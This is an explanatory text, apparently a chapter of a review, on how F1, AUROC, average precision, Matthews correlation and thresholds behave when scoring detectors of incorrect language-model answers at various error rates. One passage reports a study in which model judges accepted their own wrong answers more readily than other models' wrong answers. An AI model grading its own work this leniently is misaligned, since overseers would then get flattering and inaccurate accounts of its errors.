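*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to compute F1 on the incorrect class. Its detector splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on the doubtful ones and labels each claim supported or unsupported. The evaluation pairs each extracted claim with at most one gold claim, and only if their string similarity is at least 0.5. Only paired claims enter the confusion matrix.

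An incorrect claim that the detector never extracted therefore drops out of the calculation instead of counting as a miss. Suppose annotators marked 100 incorrect claims, and a detector extracted 70 of them, flagged 42 of those and raised 28 false alarms. On the paired claims, its recall is 42/70 = 60% and its F1 is 84 / (84 + 28 + 28) = 0.60. If the 30 errors it never extracted count as misses, its recall is 42% and its F1 is 84 / (84 + 28 + 58) = 0.49. The lower figures describe what a user gets, because the errors that were never extracted reach the user unflagged.

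*EAVer* reports a separate F1 for claim extraction, which penalises both skipped gold claims and surplus extracted ones. On one of its benchmarks this score ranges from 31% to 74%, so verdict scores in the same table can be based on quite different sets of claims. But the extraction score doesn't show how many errors a system skipped, because surplus claims also lower it without causing any errors to be missed. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores of older pipelines to such surplus claims. The share of incorrect gold claims that were matched to an extracted claim would be more useful.

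String similarity is also a crude way to compare meanings. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge closed in 1932" share most of their letters and would pass a threshold of 0.5, though one may be true and the other false. A loose paraphrase of a gold claim might fall below the threshold despite meaning the same thing. Checking a sample of the pairs by hand would show how often each error occurs.

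### From claims to whole answers

An evaluator can also turn claim verdicts into answer verdicts. The usual rule is to count an answer as flagged if the detector flags any of its claims, just as an answer is incorrect if any of its claims is incorrect.

Moving to whole answers raises the error rate, and it also changes F1 even though the detector is the same. Take the earlier example of ten-claim answers with a 2% chance of error per claim, and a detector that flags 60% of incorrect claims and 2% of correct ones. If everything is independent, the scores are these:

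| Unit | Error rate | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 2% | 60% | 38% | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Answer | 18% | 68% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.31 |

A wrong answer has ten chances to be flagged, and the rule counts it as caught even if the flag is on a correct claim, so recall rises from 60% to 68%. False alarms build up in the same way, and 18% of error-free answers have at least one. The answer-level F1 is higher than the claim-level F1 but less than twice its baseline, whereas the claim-level F1 is about twelve times its baseline.

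### The false support rate

*EAVer* reports a further measure, the false support rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that the detector labels supported:

false support rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall.

It is 100% for detector A, 40% for B and 20% for C. A paper that reports recall on the incorrect class already gives this number, but the name makes it clear that users will take the missed errors for verified facts.

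The false support rate should be reported alongside macro-F1 because macro-F1 can be higher for the detector that misses more errors. Detector B has a macro-F1 of 0.78 and detector C has 0.68, but B lets through twice as many errors. In the *EAVer* results, two older pipelines both have a macro-F1 of 63.4%, but their false support rates are 64% and 55%. The false support rate is not enough by itself either, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect rate of zero but a macro-F1 of only 0.09 at a 10% error rate.

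### Other measures called F1

Some measures called F1 are calculated differently or count something else. For example, the claim-extraction F1 in *EAVer* does not measure whether the verdicts are right, and Usmanova and colleagues report an F1 for the documents that a fact-checking system retrieves.

A closer lookalike comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a test of finding mistakes in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A model has to name the earliest wrong step or declare that every step is correct. Its accuracy on erroneous solutions is the share in which it names the right step, and its accuracy on correct solutions is the share that it accepts. The reported F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies:

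ProcessBench F1 = 2 × accuracy on erroneous × accuracy on correct / (accuracy on erroneous + accuracy on correct).

ProcessBench F1 does not use precision. It equals the ordinary F1 when there are no false alarms. For example, one model in the study accepted all the correct solutions to grade-school problems and located 7.7% of the errors, so it scores 14.3% by both formulas. The two scores differ when there are many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B located the first mistake in 44.4% of 207 erroneous solutions but accepted only 6.2% of 193 correct ones. Its ProcessBench F1 is 10.9%, whereas its ordinary F1 would be about 38%, counting a mistake located at the wrong step as a miss.

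The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On the 1,000 answers, with recall as the accuracy on erroneous answers, the ProcessBench formula gives B 0.74 and C 0.81, although B has the higher incorrect-class F1. C scores higher because the formula uses the false-alarm rate, which is fairly low for C, and ignores C's low precision. The formula usefully gives 0 to a detector that flags nothing or everything, and *ProcessBench* adopts it to balance excessive criticism against failure to spot errors. But its values aren't comparable with an incorrect-class F1.

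The shared name has already caused confusion. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for errors in reasoning about text and images, says that *ProcessBench* uses the "negative F1 score", but *ProcessBench* defines its score differently. *MPBench*'s own RM-Score averages negative F1 and F1 with equal weights. These appear to be the scores for incorrect and correct steps, which would make the RM-Score the averaged version of macro-F1.

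### What to report

A paper that evaluates a detector of incorrect content should give:

- the unit, the positive class and the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN), from which readers can compute most other measures;
- precision, recall and F1 on the incorrect class, with the F1 for flagging everything and for flagging at random at the detector's own rate;
- the formula behind any macro-F1, with the false support rate beside it;
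- whether F1 is pooled or averaged over answers, what value an undefined F1 receives, and how many error-free answers drew a false alarm;
- for detectors that extract their own claims, the matching rule and the number of incorrect gold claims left without a match.

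## How the error rate and the threshold change the score

A detector's F1 on the incorrect class depends partly on how common errors are in the data. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a detector can score 0.80 on one dataset and 0.34 on another only because errors are rarer in the second. The score also depends on the threshold and on the data the researcher used to choose it.

### One detector at four error rates

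Suppose a detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and a share π of the items is incorrect. Out of n items it catches πrn errors and raises (1 − π)fn false alarms. Its precision is therefore

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Changing the proportions of the two classes leaves recall and the false-alarm rate alone, because each covers only one class, but it changes precision. Putting the formula for precision into the formula for F1 gives

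F1 = 2r / (1 + r − f + f/π).

The error rate appears only in the last term of the denominator, f/π, which grows as errors become rarer. The table follows a detector with r = 0.7 and f = 0.05 through four error rates:

| Error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 140 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
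| 10% | 70 | 45 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 14 | 49 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

F1 falls slowly at first and then quickly as incorrect items become rarer. Once fewer than one item in 15 is incorrect, most of this detector's flags are wrong. Accuracy rises with every row of the table, because the detector classifies 95% of correct items correctly but only 70% of incorrect ones.

This detector would have an F1 of 0.80 on a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items. If a company used it on a model that makes errors in 2% of its answers, its F1 would be 0.34, and it would raise more than three false alarms for every error it caught.

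*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case from another field, the use of language-identification classifiers to collect web pages in rare languages. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in the target language, and the classifier has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. It finds 9,900 of those pages, along with about 10 million in other languages, so less than 0.1% of the collection is in the right language. The real classifiers had a median F1 above 96% on balanced test data, yet for many of the less common languages only about 5% of the collected text was in the right language. Rarity was one cause, and another was that web text is much messier than the text the classifiers were trained on.

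### Comparing scores across datasets and models

Two F1 scores from datasets with different error rates do not show which detector is better. A detector with a recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 is worse on both measures than the one in the table. But its F1 would be 0.71 on a balanced dataset, higher than the 0.65 that the better detector gets at a 10% error rate.

Even when two detectors are scored on the same data, the error rate can determine which has the higher F1. In the 1,000-answer example, where 10% of the answers are incorrect, detector B has an F1 of 0.60 and detector C has 0.47. If half the answers were incorrect and both detectors kept their recall and false-alarm rates, C would have the higher F1, at 0.81 to B's 0.73. Their scores would be equal if about 26% of the answers were incorrect.

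Error rates can differ this much within a single benchmark. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detection methods on answers from four small language models and found that the error rate differed 37-fold across three subject areas. If the rates ranged from 2% to 74%, which is a 37-fold difference, the detector in the table would score 0.34 at 2% and 0.82 at 74%. Each area had 200 answers, so the area with the lowest rate had at most five incorrect ones.

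F1 also falls when the model that writes the answers improves. Suppose a company replaces its language model and the error rate drops from 10% to 2%. If r and f stay at 0.7 and 0.05, the detector's F1 drops from 0.65 to 0.34. Users are better off, because only 6 errors per 1,000 answers now get past the detector instead of 30. But the person who checks the flags now has to read an average of 4.5 to find an error, up from 1.6. The lower score reflects this real drop in the value of the flags, even though the detector recognises errors as well as before.

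### When most answers are incorrect

The same arithmetic inflates F1 when errors are common. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) studied two mixture-of-experts models in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. These models consist of many small networks and use only a few for each token. The researchers trained detectors on the models' internal signals and compared them with existing methods, using labels from another language model.

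One of the two models, OLMoE, is small, and many of the questions were about recent news. In the training data, 83% of its answers were labeled incorrect, as were between 77% and 95% in the five test sets. Seven of the 14 methods had an average F1 above 0.94 on OLMoE's answers. Fonseca and colleagues call these scores inflated, attribute them to the high proportion of incorrect answers, and advise readers to rely more on AUROC, the probability that a random incorrect answer gets a higher risk score than a random correct one.

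Their published counts allow a comparison with flagging every answer:

| Method | AUROC, OLMoE | F1, OLMoE | AUROC, Gemma 4 | F1, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.500 | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.684 |
| Perplexity | 0.172 | 0.944 | 0.608 | 0.405 |
| Attention score | 0.634 | 0.945 | 0.718 | 0.684 |
| Best new detector by F1 | 0.874 | 0.951 | 0.896 | 0.849 |

(All figures are averages over the five test sets.)

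On OLMoE, the best detector's F1 is 0.006 higher than that of flagging every answer. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's wording is under its own predictions, mostly gives OLMoE's correct answers higher risk scores than its incorrect ones, but its F1 is still 0.944. The second model, Gemma 4, answered incorrectly between 43% and 58% of the time. Perplexity ranks Gemma 4's answers better than chance, but its F1 is less than half as high as on OLMoE. The attention score, computed from the weights a model gives to earlier words, has the same F1 to three decimals as flagging every answer on all five test sets for both models, so it almost certainly flagged every answer.

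F1 on the incorrect class is a safeguard against trivial detectors only when incorrect answers are the minority. When they are the majority, as with OLMoE, a detector can score well by flagging every answer. F1 on the correct class would be informative in that case, because the same detector would score 0.

### Recomputing a score for the expected error rate

A reader who knows a detector's recall and false-alarm rate can calculate its precision and F1 at any error rate. Caswell and colleagues recommend for this reason that papers report the false-alarm rate along with precision and recall. If a paper leaves it out, the reader can recover it from the other figures:

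f = πr × (1 − precision) / ((1 − π) × precision).

Lakshmi Narayanan and his co-authors tested several small models on scientific and clinical claims. One of them, Qwen3 8B, found 80% of the contradicted claims and had an F1 of 0.78 on them, which implies a precision of about 0.76. Since 7.5% of the claims were contradicted, the false-alarm rate was about 2%. If only 1% of the claims were contradicted, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.28 and an F1 of about 0.42.

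The expected error rate has to come from the user's own data, ideally from a random sample of outputs that people have labelled. If the true rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, Qwen's F1 would be 0.27, and at 2% it would be 0.57. Because a rough estimate leaves such a wide range of possible scores, it makes sense to calculate the score for the lowest and highest plausible rates.

The calculation assumes that r and f are the same on the new data as in the test. They are if the new incorrect items are as easy to detect as those in the test, and the new correct items are as easy to recognize as correct. This is a strong assumption because each rate is an average over many kinds of item. Caswell and colleagues note that a classifier for Nigerian Pidgin raises far more false alarms on English text than on text in most other languages, so its overall false-alarm rate depends on how much of the data is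 in English. A detector of false claims could likewise raise more false alarms on claims about medicine than on claims about sport.

Recall is likely to change when a better model writes the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solve problems with 15 that check the solutions. Weak solvers often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which the checkers caught easily. Stronger solvers made fewer of these errors, so a larger share of their errors were subtle. The checkers also accepted a higher proportion of correct solutions from stronger solvers, so the false-alarm rate fell too.

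The two changes move F1 in opposite directions. Suppose the error rate drops to 2% and the detector's recall drops from 0.7 to 0.5. With f still at 0.05, F1 would be 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.34. If f also fell to 0.03, F1 would be 0.34, as predicted, even though the detector would miss half of the errors. A correct prediction of F1 therefore does not prove that r and f have stayed the same.

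Recall can also drop when a model judges its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a judge accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers, its recall on those answers is 70%. Multiplying the odds of acceptance by 2.3 would reduce recall to about 50%, and multiplying them by 8.5 would reduce it to about 21%. A company that uses the same model to write and check answers therefore needs to measure recall on that model's own errors.

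### The threshold that maximises F1

Lowering the threshold flags more items, which usually catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. A scorer's outputs are calibrated probabilities if they match how often items are incorrect, so that about 30% of the items scored 0.3 are incorrect. For such a scorer, a simple rule gives the threshold with the highest F1.

F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of flags plus the number of errors. Suppose someone flags one more item, whose probability of being incorrect is p. The expected numerator grows by 2p, and the denominator grows by 1, because there is one more flag and the number of errors stays the same. Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises its value only if 2p is greater than the fraction was before. Flagging the item therefore raises the expected F1 only if

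p > F1 / 2.

This section treats the counts as equal to their expected values, which is accurate for large datasets. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best threshold is half the best F1 the scorer can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5.

Suppose a calibrated scorer sorts 1,000 answers into four groups:

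| Probability of being incorrect | Answers | Errors | F1 if the detector flags this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 0.025 | 800 | 20 | 0.18 |

F1 is 0.53 after adding the first group. Half of that is 0.27, so adding the group at 0.4 raises F1, to 0.60. Half of 0.60 is 0.30, so adding the group at 0.2 would lower it. The usual default threshold of 0.5 would include only the first group.

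The same reasoning applies to F-beta, where the best threshold is the highest achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β². *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) derives an upper limit of 1/(1 + β²) for this threshold. With β = 2, a detector should flag every item whose probability of being incorrect is above 0.2, and often items with much lower probabilities.

The probabilities themselves depend on the error rate. If a scorer is calibrated on balanced data, using it at an error rate of π requires multiplying its odds by π/(1 − π), again assuming that only the class proportions have changed. An answer with a 0.5 probability of being incorrect on the balanced data has a probability of 0.02 when 2% of answers are incorrect.

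When the threshold is chosen to maximise F1, whether an answer gets a flag depends on the other answers in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. It gets a flag if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5. In that batch, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3.

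A worse scorer also gets a lower threshold. If the best achievable F1 is 0.60, the threshold is 0.30, which is right for a user who thinks a missed error is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the best achievable F1 is 0.20, the threshold is 0.10, which is right only if a missed error is 9 times as bad. But how bad a missed error is for the user doesn't depend on the scorer. A user who knows that a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm should always flag items with a probability of error above 1/(1 + k).

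In the extreme case, an uninformative scorer gives every item the same probability of being an error, which equals the error rate π if the scorer is calibrated. Flagging every item gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The threshold for flagging is half of that, π/(1 + π), which is always less than π. Flagging every item therefore maximizes F1, however rare errors are.

Lipton and colleagues saw the effect when they built a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They set a separate threshold for each term to maximise average F1 across the terms. The system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. It had almost no information about platypuses, so its best F1 for the term was about 0.0005 and its threshold was half of that. A company that sets separate F1-maximising thresholds for different topics could end up flagging every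 answer on the topics where its detector is least able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and a good average F1 could hide the problem.

With a threshold of 0.5, a weak calibrated scorer predicts the larger class. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, compared ten calibrated scorers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Three of them had the same accuracy, 0.6888, and the same F1 on the correct class, 0.8157. Passing every answer gives those scores when 68.88% of the answers are correct, so the three scorers apparently never gave any answer a probability of error above 0.5. On BIG-Bench, another collection of tasks, one scorer had an F1 of 0 on the correct class and an accuracy of 0.60, which fits a detector that flagged every answer in data where 60% were incorrect.

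### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Many scorers are not calibrated, so researchers usually choose a threshold by trying many and keeping the one with the highest F1. If they do this on the test set and report that F1, the score is too high. Each threshold's F1 depends partly on which items happened to be in the test set, and picking the highest favours thresholds that happen to suit those items.

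Lipton and colleagues show that F1 is especially prone to this problem when the positive class is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are incorrect and a scorer assigns scores at random. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.04. The answer with the highest score has a 2% chance of being incorrect, and if it is, flagging only that answer gives an F1 of 0.095. In that case, a researcher who tunes the threshold on these answers would pick one that does at least that well. On a new set of 1,000 answers, flagging a single random one would give an average F1 of about 0.002. By their calculation, a lucky hit on one item can beat flagging everything whenever the dataset has fewer than (1 − π)/π² items, where π is the error rate. At a 2% error rate, that limit is 2,450 items.

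Published results sometimes include this kind of tuning. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) compared ways of telling correct answers from partly correct ones, using questions about a company handbook. It reports F1 on the correct class at the thresholds that gave the highest F1, and mentions no separate data for choosing them. The best method scored 0.81. Each question had one correct and one partly correct answer, so accepting every answer scores 0.67, and tuning on the test set can't give less than that. One variant scored 0.66, about the same as accepting everything. All the methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

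The usual solution is to tune the threshold on one part of the labelled data and test on another. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) chose one threshold for each scorer on a validation set that shared no items with the test set, then kept it fixed for all 800 test items.

The tuning data must also be separate from the data used to build the scorer. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection in sound recordings, used a filter that measured how far each sound was from a reference set of true coughs and rejected sounds beyond a threshold. The reference coughs came from the validation set, which was also used to choose the threshold, so the distances measured on that set were too small. F1 was 82.0% on the validation set and 34.3% on the test set. Together with the published precision figures, these scores imply that recall fell from about 71% to about 21%.

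Fonseca and colleagues had a similar problem with a detector that used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. It had the best average AUROC on Gemma's answers, 0.912, but its average F1 was only 0.553, below the 0.684 for flagging every answer. They conclude that its threshold did not carry over to other datasets. This may be partly because they chose the threshold on the same data they used for the final round of training, where a flexible classifier tends to give unusually confident scores.

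When labelled data are too scarce to set some aside, researchers can tune on out-of-fold predictions. They divide the data into parts and score each part with a version of the detector trained on the others, so no item is scored by a detector trained on its label.

Another approach is to cap the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that are flagged, at the highest level the user will accept. With 900 correct answers and a cap of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 45th highest risk score among those answers. This requires only correct items, which are plentiful when errors are rare. *SENTRA* (2025), a paper on detecting text written by language models, recommends setting the threshold on web pages from before the release of GPT-2, an early language model, because people must have written almost all of that text.

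*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, uses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, calculated on out-of-fold predictions. The limit is 1% because operators reported that users start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that rate.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough depends on the error rate. If 2% of answers are incorrect, the detector needs a recall of at least 49% for half of its flags to be right. If 0.5% are incorrect, about two out of three flags would be false alarms even if the detector caught every error.

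A single threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates on different kinds of text. *Gate AI* checks for this by finding the threshold that would give the target false-alarm rate on each data source and reporting how widely those thresholds vary. If they vary a lot, the common threshold produces too many false alarms on some sources and is needlessly strict on others.

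## Other measures for rare errors and the dispute over them

F1 on the incorrect class describes a detector at a single threshold and ignores the correct answers that the detector passes. Other measures avoid one or both of these limits. AUROC and average precision score a whole ranking without requiring a chosen threshold. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation score a set of flags using all four cells of the confusion matrix. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate evaluates a ranking at only one threshold.

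### AUROC and average precision

Both measures need a label and a risk score for every item. Suppose a scorer ranks ten answers from most to least suspect, and the three incorrect ones are in places 1, 3 and 6.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. It equals the chance that a random incorrect answer ranks above a random correct one. Three incorrect and seven correct answers make 21 pairs, and the incorrect answer ranks higher in 17 of them, so AUROC is 17/21 = 0.81.

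A random scorer has an AUROC of 0.5 at any error rate. AUROC also stays the same when only the class proportions change, which makes it easier than F1 to compare across datasets. But it doesn't show how many flags would be wrong. An AUROC that pools all questions also doesn't show how well a scorer ranks answers to the same question. Measuring that requires a within-question AUROC.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where the incorrect answers appear. In the example, the incorrect answers are ranked first, third and sixth, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 0.72. It is close to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and many papers use the two names interchangeably.

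A random scorer's average precision is about equal to the error rate, so 0.30 is good if 2% of the items are incorrect but no better than chance if 30% are. Average precision also changes little when an incorrect answer is ranked near the bottom. If the last incorrect answer moved from place 6 to place 10, average precision would fall from 0.72 to 0.66, while AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.62.

Neither AUROC nor average precision helps anyone choose a threshold. If detectors B and C from the 1,000-answer example were the same scorer at two thresholds, they would have the same AUROC, about 0.85, and the same average precision, about 0.45.

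### Three measures that need a threshold

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the shares of incorrect and correct items that a detector classifies correctly:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2.

A detector that flags items at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average, however many it flags, and a detector that flags nothing also scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is low, because it counts false alarms only as a share of the correct items.

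The Matthews correlation (MCC) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between labels and flags, with both coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Detector B's coefficient is (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / √(100 × 100 × 900 × 900) = 0.56. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of measures for clinical AI, gives the range as −1 for a completely wrong detector to +1 for a perfect one, with values near 0 for random guessing. The coefficient is undefined for detector A, which flags nothing, though software often reports it as 0. It doesn't show whether a detector's mistakes are mostly missed errors or mostly false alarms.

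To calculate recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, an evaluator caps the share of correct answers that may be flagged, say at 5%, sets the threshold to meet that cap, and reports the resulting recall. Random scores give a recall equal to the cap. The result doesn't measure recall at other caps, or precision at any cap. A strict cap also needs many correct answers. With 900 correct answers, the threshold for a 1% cap depends on the nine with the highest risk scores.

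### The costs behind each ranking of B and C

Detector B catches 60 of the 100 errors with 40 false alarms, and C catches 80 with 160. All the measures in this table are calculated correctly, but they don't agree on the better detector:

| Measure | B | C | False alarms at which C would tie with B | False alarms allowed per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.82 | 60 | 1 |
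| Incorrect-class F1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 87 | 2.3 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.56 | 0.44 | 92 | 2.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.81 | 220 | 9 |

The last two columns show how many false alarms C could raise, while still catching 80 errors, before its score fell to B's. C actually raises 160, which is six more than B for each extra error it catches. Balanced accuracy would allow nine extra false alarms per extra error, so it ranks C higher. The other measures would allow fewer than three, so they rank B higher. C is the better choice for a company if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm.

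Balanced accuracy implicitly treats a missed error as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the error rate. This ratio is the number of correct items per incorrect one, and it depends only on the error rate. It is 9 when 10% of items are incorrect and 99 when 1% are. A ratio of 99 may be right for errors in drug dosages, but it is unlikely to be right for errors in film reviews.

For F1 and the Matthews correlation, the ratio also depends on which detectors are being compared. At a 10% error rate, both measures imply a ratio between 2 and 3 for detectors about as good as B.

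### A high AUROC with mostly wrong flags

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are incorrect, and a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It catches 90 errors and flags 990 correct answers. Its precision is 90/1,080, or about 0.08, so eleven of every twelve answers it flags are correct.

This detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and the scorer behind it can have an AUROC of 0.90, which is the area if straight lines join its one known point to the corners of the ROC plot. Incorrect-class F1 is only 0.15, and the Matthews correlation is 0.26. AUROC and balanced accuracy are high because both measure false alarms as a share of correct answers, and the 990 false alarms are 10% of those. They are also 92% of the flags that a person would have to read.

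A company could not use these flags to block answers automatically, since it would block eleven good answers for every bad one. But an editor who would otherwise read all 10,000 answers could check only the 1,080 flagged ones, which would save 89% of the work and still find 90% of the errors.

### The case for precision-recall curves

Examples like this one underlie a long-standing preference for precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers about a classifier's reliability. They blame "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity" (1 minus the false-alarm rate).

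The detector above shows how the mistake happens. On a ROC plot, its point lies near the top left corner, where a perfect detector would be. At a 1% error rate most of its flags are wrong, but a reader may take its specificity of 0.9 to mean that most are right. That would be true if half the answers were incorrect, since precision would then be 0.9, and the ROC plot doesn't show the error rate. On a precision-recall plot, the detector's recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.08 put its point near the bottom, which makes the problem obvious.

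This shows that people can easily misread ROC plots of rare events, but it doesn't show that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better single number for choosing between scorers, or that the ROC curve contains less information. Anyone who knows the error rate can use the formula for precision to convert each ROC point with nonzero recall into a point on the precision-recall plot.

### The reply from McDermott and colleagues

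Many researchers have concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most commonly cited paper recommends the precision-recall curve for imbalanced data but never says that the area under it is preferable.

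Their own argument begins by writing the two measures in the same form. For each incorrect item, set the threshold at its risk score and note the false-alarm rate there. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. AUPRC is calculated in the same way, except that each rate is first divided by the share of all items flagged at that threshold and multiplied by the share of items that are correct:

AUROC = 1 − mean(false-alarm rate)

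AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean(false-alarm rate / share flagged).

The share of answers flagged is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes a false alarm there count for much more. The error rate is a constant in the formula, the same for every scorer tested on the same data. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the two measures differ in how they weight mistakes across the ranking, and that class imbalance should not determine which one to use.

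They then define a mistake as an incorrect item ranked immediately below a correct one, and prove that swapping the two always raises AUROC by the same amount but raises AUPRC more when the pair is nearer the top. The ten-answer ranking has a mistake at places 2 and 3 and another at places 5 and 6:

| Ranking | Places of the incorrect answers | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3, 6 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
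| Places 2 and 3 swapped | 1, 2, 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Places 5 and 6 swapped | 1, 3, 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

AUPRC's extra weight on the highest-scored items can unfairly favor groups of items with higher error rates. Suppose 5% of a model's claims about history are wrong and 1% of its claims about medicine. History claims will tend to have higher risk scores, so a researcher who selects scorers by AUPRC will tend to pick those that improve on history. McDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for a scorer that is calibrated on the group with the lower error rate, as that rate approaches zero.

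They also simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they shuffled the ranking slightly in up to 15 ways and kept the best version. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, but selecting by AUPRC made it worse within the group with the lower rate. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets about people, split by sex and by race, the bias grew as the groups' positive rates moved apart, but the results were mixed where the rates were similar.

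They advise using AUROC when nobody knows yet how the scorer will be used, or when missed positives are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC only when false positives are worse than missed positives and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They add that papers can report both.

The proofs show how each measure weights mistakes, but they can't show that equal weights suit a particular user. For example, two scorers might each rank the same 10,000 answers, of which 100 are incorrect. Scorer X puts 50 errors at the top of its ranking and scatters the other 50 at random among the rest. Scorer Y scatters all 100 errors at random through the top half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but average precision is about 0.52 for X and 0.02 for Y.

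An editor with time to check 50 answers would find 50 errors with X and probably only one with Y, so average precision ranks the scorers correctly for the editor. A company that has to catch every error would need to read about 5,000 answers with Y but nearly all 10,000 with X. Average precision ranks the scorers the wrong way round for this company, as McDermott and colleagues would predict, but AUROC doesn't rank Y above X either. A user for whom missed errors would do serious harm would learn more from the false-alarm rate at a recall of 95% or 99% than from average precision or AUROC.

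McDermott and colleagues also answer the complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high on imbalanced data. They argue that how high a score is doesn't matter when comparing models, as long as it rises for the right improvements. That is true for a researcher choosing between two scorers. But someone deciding whether to use a scorer at all needs to know how often its flags will be right, which can't be determined from an AUROC of 0.90.

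### Matthews correlation against F1

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that accuracy and F1 can give inflated results, especially on imbalanced data, while the Matthews correlation is high only if a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Unlike F1, the Matthews correlation accounts for true negatives and stays the same if the two classes swap roles.

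Their argument is strongest when the positive class is the majority. If 95% of answers are incorrect, a detector that flags 99% of answers at random has an F1 of about 0.97 and a Matthews correlation of about 0. The inflated F1 scores on OLMoE's answers are an example.

The inflation disappears when incorrect answers are the minority. At a 10% error rate, flagging every answer as incorrect gives an F1 of only 0.18. The choice of positive class isn't arbitrary either, because the user wants to find errors, and even Powers accepts F1 in that case.

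As errors become rarer, the Matthews correlation also becomes less sensitive to true negatives. With a very large number of them, the formula reduces to √(precision × recall), the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two rates. The geometric mean is more lenient when one rate is much lower than the other, and this can reverse a ranking. Here are two detectors on 10,000 answers, 100 of them incorrect:

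| Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Incorrect-class F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 990 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The right order depends on how many false alarms a user will accept to catch one more error. The detector in the top row catches 70 more errors but raises 910 more false alarms, or 13 for each extra error. A user who would accept that ratio should prefer this detector.

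The Matthews correlation isn't comparable across error rates either. It is 0.67 for the earlier detector, with a recall of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, when half the items are incorrect. It drops to 0.61 at an error rate of 10% and 0.37 at 2%, which is a smaller fall than F1's but still large.

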